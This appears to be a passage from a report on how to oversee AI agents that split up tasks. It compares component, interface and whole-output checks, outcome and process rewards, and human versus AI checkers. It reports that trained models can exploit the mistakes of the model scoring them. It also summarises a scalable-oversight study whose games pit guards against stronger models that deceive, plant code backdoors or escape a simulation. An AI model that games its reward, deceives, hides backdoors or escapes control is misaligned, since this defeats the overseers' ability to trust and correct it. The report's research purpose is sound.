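Someone also has to be responsible for comparing the instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that when agents pass work to other agents, whoever runs the software coordinating them should oversee the whole chain. That operator is well placed to see all the instructions and enforce shared limits automatically.

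Leaves are the easiest place to do a lot of automatic checking. Component faults remained common at AT&T even after reviews, but voting among repeated answers was enough to solve the million-step puzzle. People should focus on leaves where the votes are close, the models are likely to share a mistake, or a mistake would be especially harmful.

Whoever checks the merge should be able to see all the answers. Rechecking the combined answer helped most in the puzzles split between two agents, and Heng's check of the whole network found conflicts that separate agents had left. A model can do this comparison quickly if the answers fit in its context, but people should decide how much disruption to a city is worth a cheaper transit system.

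Checking the whole output can reveal a fault from any of the other four places, and it made Cemri and colleagues' agents more successful. It protects less well against errors by agents that act in the world, since they may do harm before the work is finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents as they work. Since nobody can approve every step, the Singapore Consensus recommends human decisions at points chosen by how risky the action is and how easily someone could undo it.

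### Rewarding the steps or the result

Developers make a similar choice when they train models to reason. *Outcome supervision* rewards a model for its final answer, while *process supervision* scores the intermediate steps. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, outcome rewards take little effort to assign when a program can check the answer, but they don't show which step caused a failure.

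Early results favoured process supervision in some ways. Developers often train a separate model, called a reward model, to do the scoring. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), reward models trained on scored steps were better at picking out correct solutions, especially from many candidates. Process supervision also made models less likely to reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. However, reward models trained only on final answers surprisingly came to give similar feedback on steps.

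Outcome rewards later became common because they cost little and are usually reliable. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, gives the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 as an example. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a model that scores steps can be biased or badly calibrated, and that the model in training may learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that process rewards can encourage needlessly long reasoning. Human scores for steps avoid some of these problems, but *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a trade-off between the accuracy of the scores and the number developers can afford to collect.

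An outcome reward checks the whole output, so it penalises any fault that spoils the answer, whether in a component or an interface. A process reward is closer to a leaf check, although a scorer who sees all the earlier steps can also notice contradictions between them. Combining the two makes sense when a program can verify the answer, but decomposition-based oversight is meant mainly for questions where no program can. On those questions, developers have to rely more on judging steps, and training may then push errors into places the scorer cannot see.

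### People and models as checkers

A second checker is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI model check facts. Combining their ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. When people could see the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the search results and evidence, their trust was better placed.

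The benefit can be very small, though. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgements was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than using the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9 per cent of items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could have added at most 8.9 points. Having people recheck everything a model has already checked would therefore be wasteful.

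Adding a second AI reviewer may help less than adding a human one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. AI reviewers shared 20.9 per cent of their specific criticisms with each other, compared with 3.4 per cent for human reviewers. A panel of three AI reviewers identified 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that human reviewers criticised, but made only 46 per cent of the humans' specific criticisms. Most of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct, so a panel of humans and AI has advantages for checking a whole output.

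A system is harder to check when it is more capable than its checker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. They rated the models with Elo, the chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in 11. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general ability was 400 points above the guard's.

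| Game | The guard's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side after a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

The result for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates for all four games also allow for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every check has to succeed.

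Extra layers of oversight are worth adding only where finding a flaw is easier than hiding it. Suppose a guard succeeds half the time against an opponent of equal ability. One check across a 400-point ability gap then succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point checks lowers this to 6 per cent, because each check succeeds only 24 per cent of the time and both must succeed. But if the guard has a 400-point advantage against an opponent of equal ability, one check across the full gap succeeds 50 per cent of the time and a chain of two succeeds 58 per cent.

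Engels and colleagues used models that are now old and told them to deceive. The flaws in Backdoor Code were also simpler than real ones, which may span several files. A guard could find it even harder to detect a flaw that lies between components.

### The case for checking components first

Checking components has practical advantages that the model of effort leaves out. Removing component faults first makes the remaining integration failures easier to interpret, which in effect lowers *c* for interfaces. It also avoids some late repairs. Huang and colleagues note that fixing an error in use usually costs about ten times as much as fixing it during testing.

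However, checking components first does not require giving them the most effort. In the invented example, if better models cut component faults from 60 to 10 and interface faults stayed the same, the best allocation would give interfaces 2.92 of the 3 units. Automatic tests could shift human effort in a similar way by removing most component faults before a person reviews the work. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) makes the general point that a reviewer who rechecks a reliable module has less time for a fragile one.

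### The case for splitting less

A supervisor can also reduce the number of interfaces by dividing the work into fewer pieces. The evidence for doing so is that agents did worse when they had to share closely connected coding jobs or puzzles that one agent could solve alone.

The *VReAct* pilot found an even larger loss from dividing the work. The system answered correctly in 12 of 15 runs when it treated the question as one task, but in only 1 of 12 when it followed a plan. Each run had a limit of 12 steps, so a plan with four subtasks left three steps for each, just enough to find a document, read it and answer. If a search failed, there were no steps left to try another. The sample is tiny and a larger limit might have helped, but the pilot shows that dividing a task can leave too few steps for each part.

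Suppose that leaving the work whole in the invented example halved the harm from interface faults and left the component faults unchanged. The total possible harm would fall from 140 to 100. Catching 63 per cent of the faults in the divided work takes 3 units of effort. With the same 3 units of effort available, undivided work would be the better choice as long as catching 63 per cent of its faults took less than about 4.4 units, which is nearly 50 per cent more.

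Splitting work is still worthwhile when the pieces are nearly independent, as in the financial research where teams did much better than single agents. It can also be necessary when the checker cannot understand the whole work. Even then, one agent could write the complete answer, and several checkers could each examine a different part with access to the rest.
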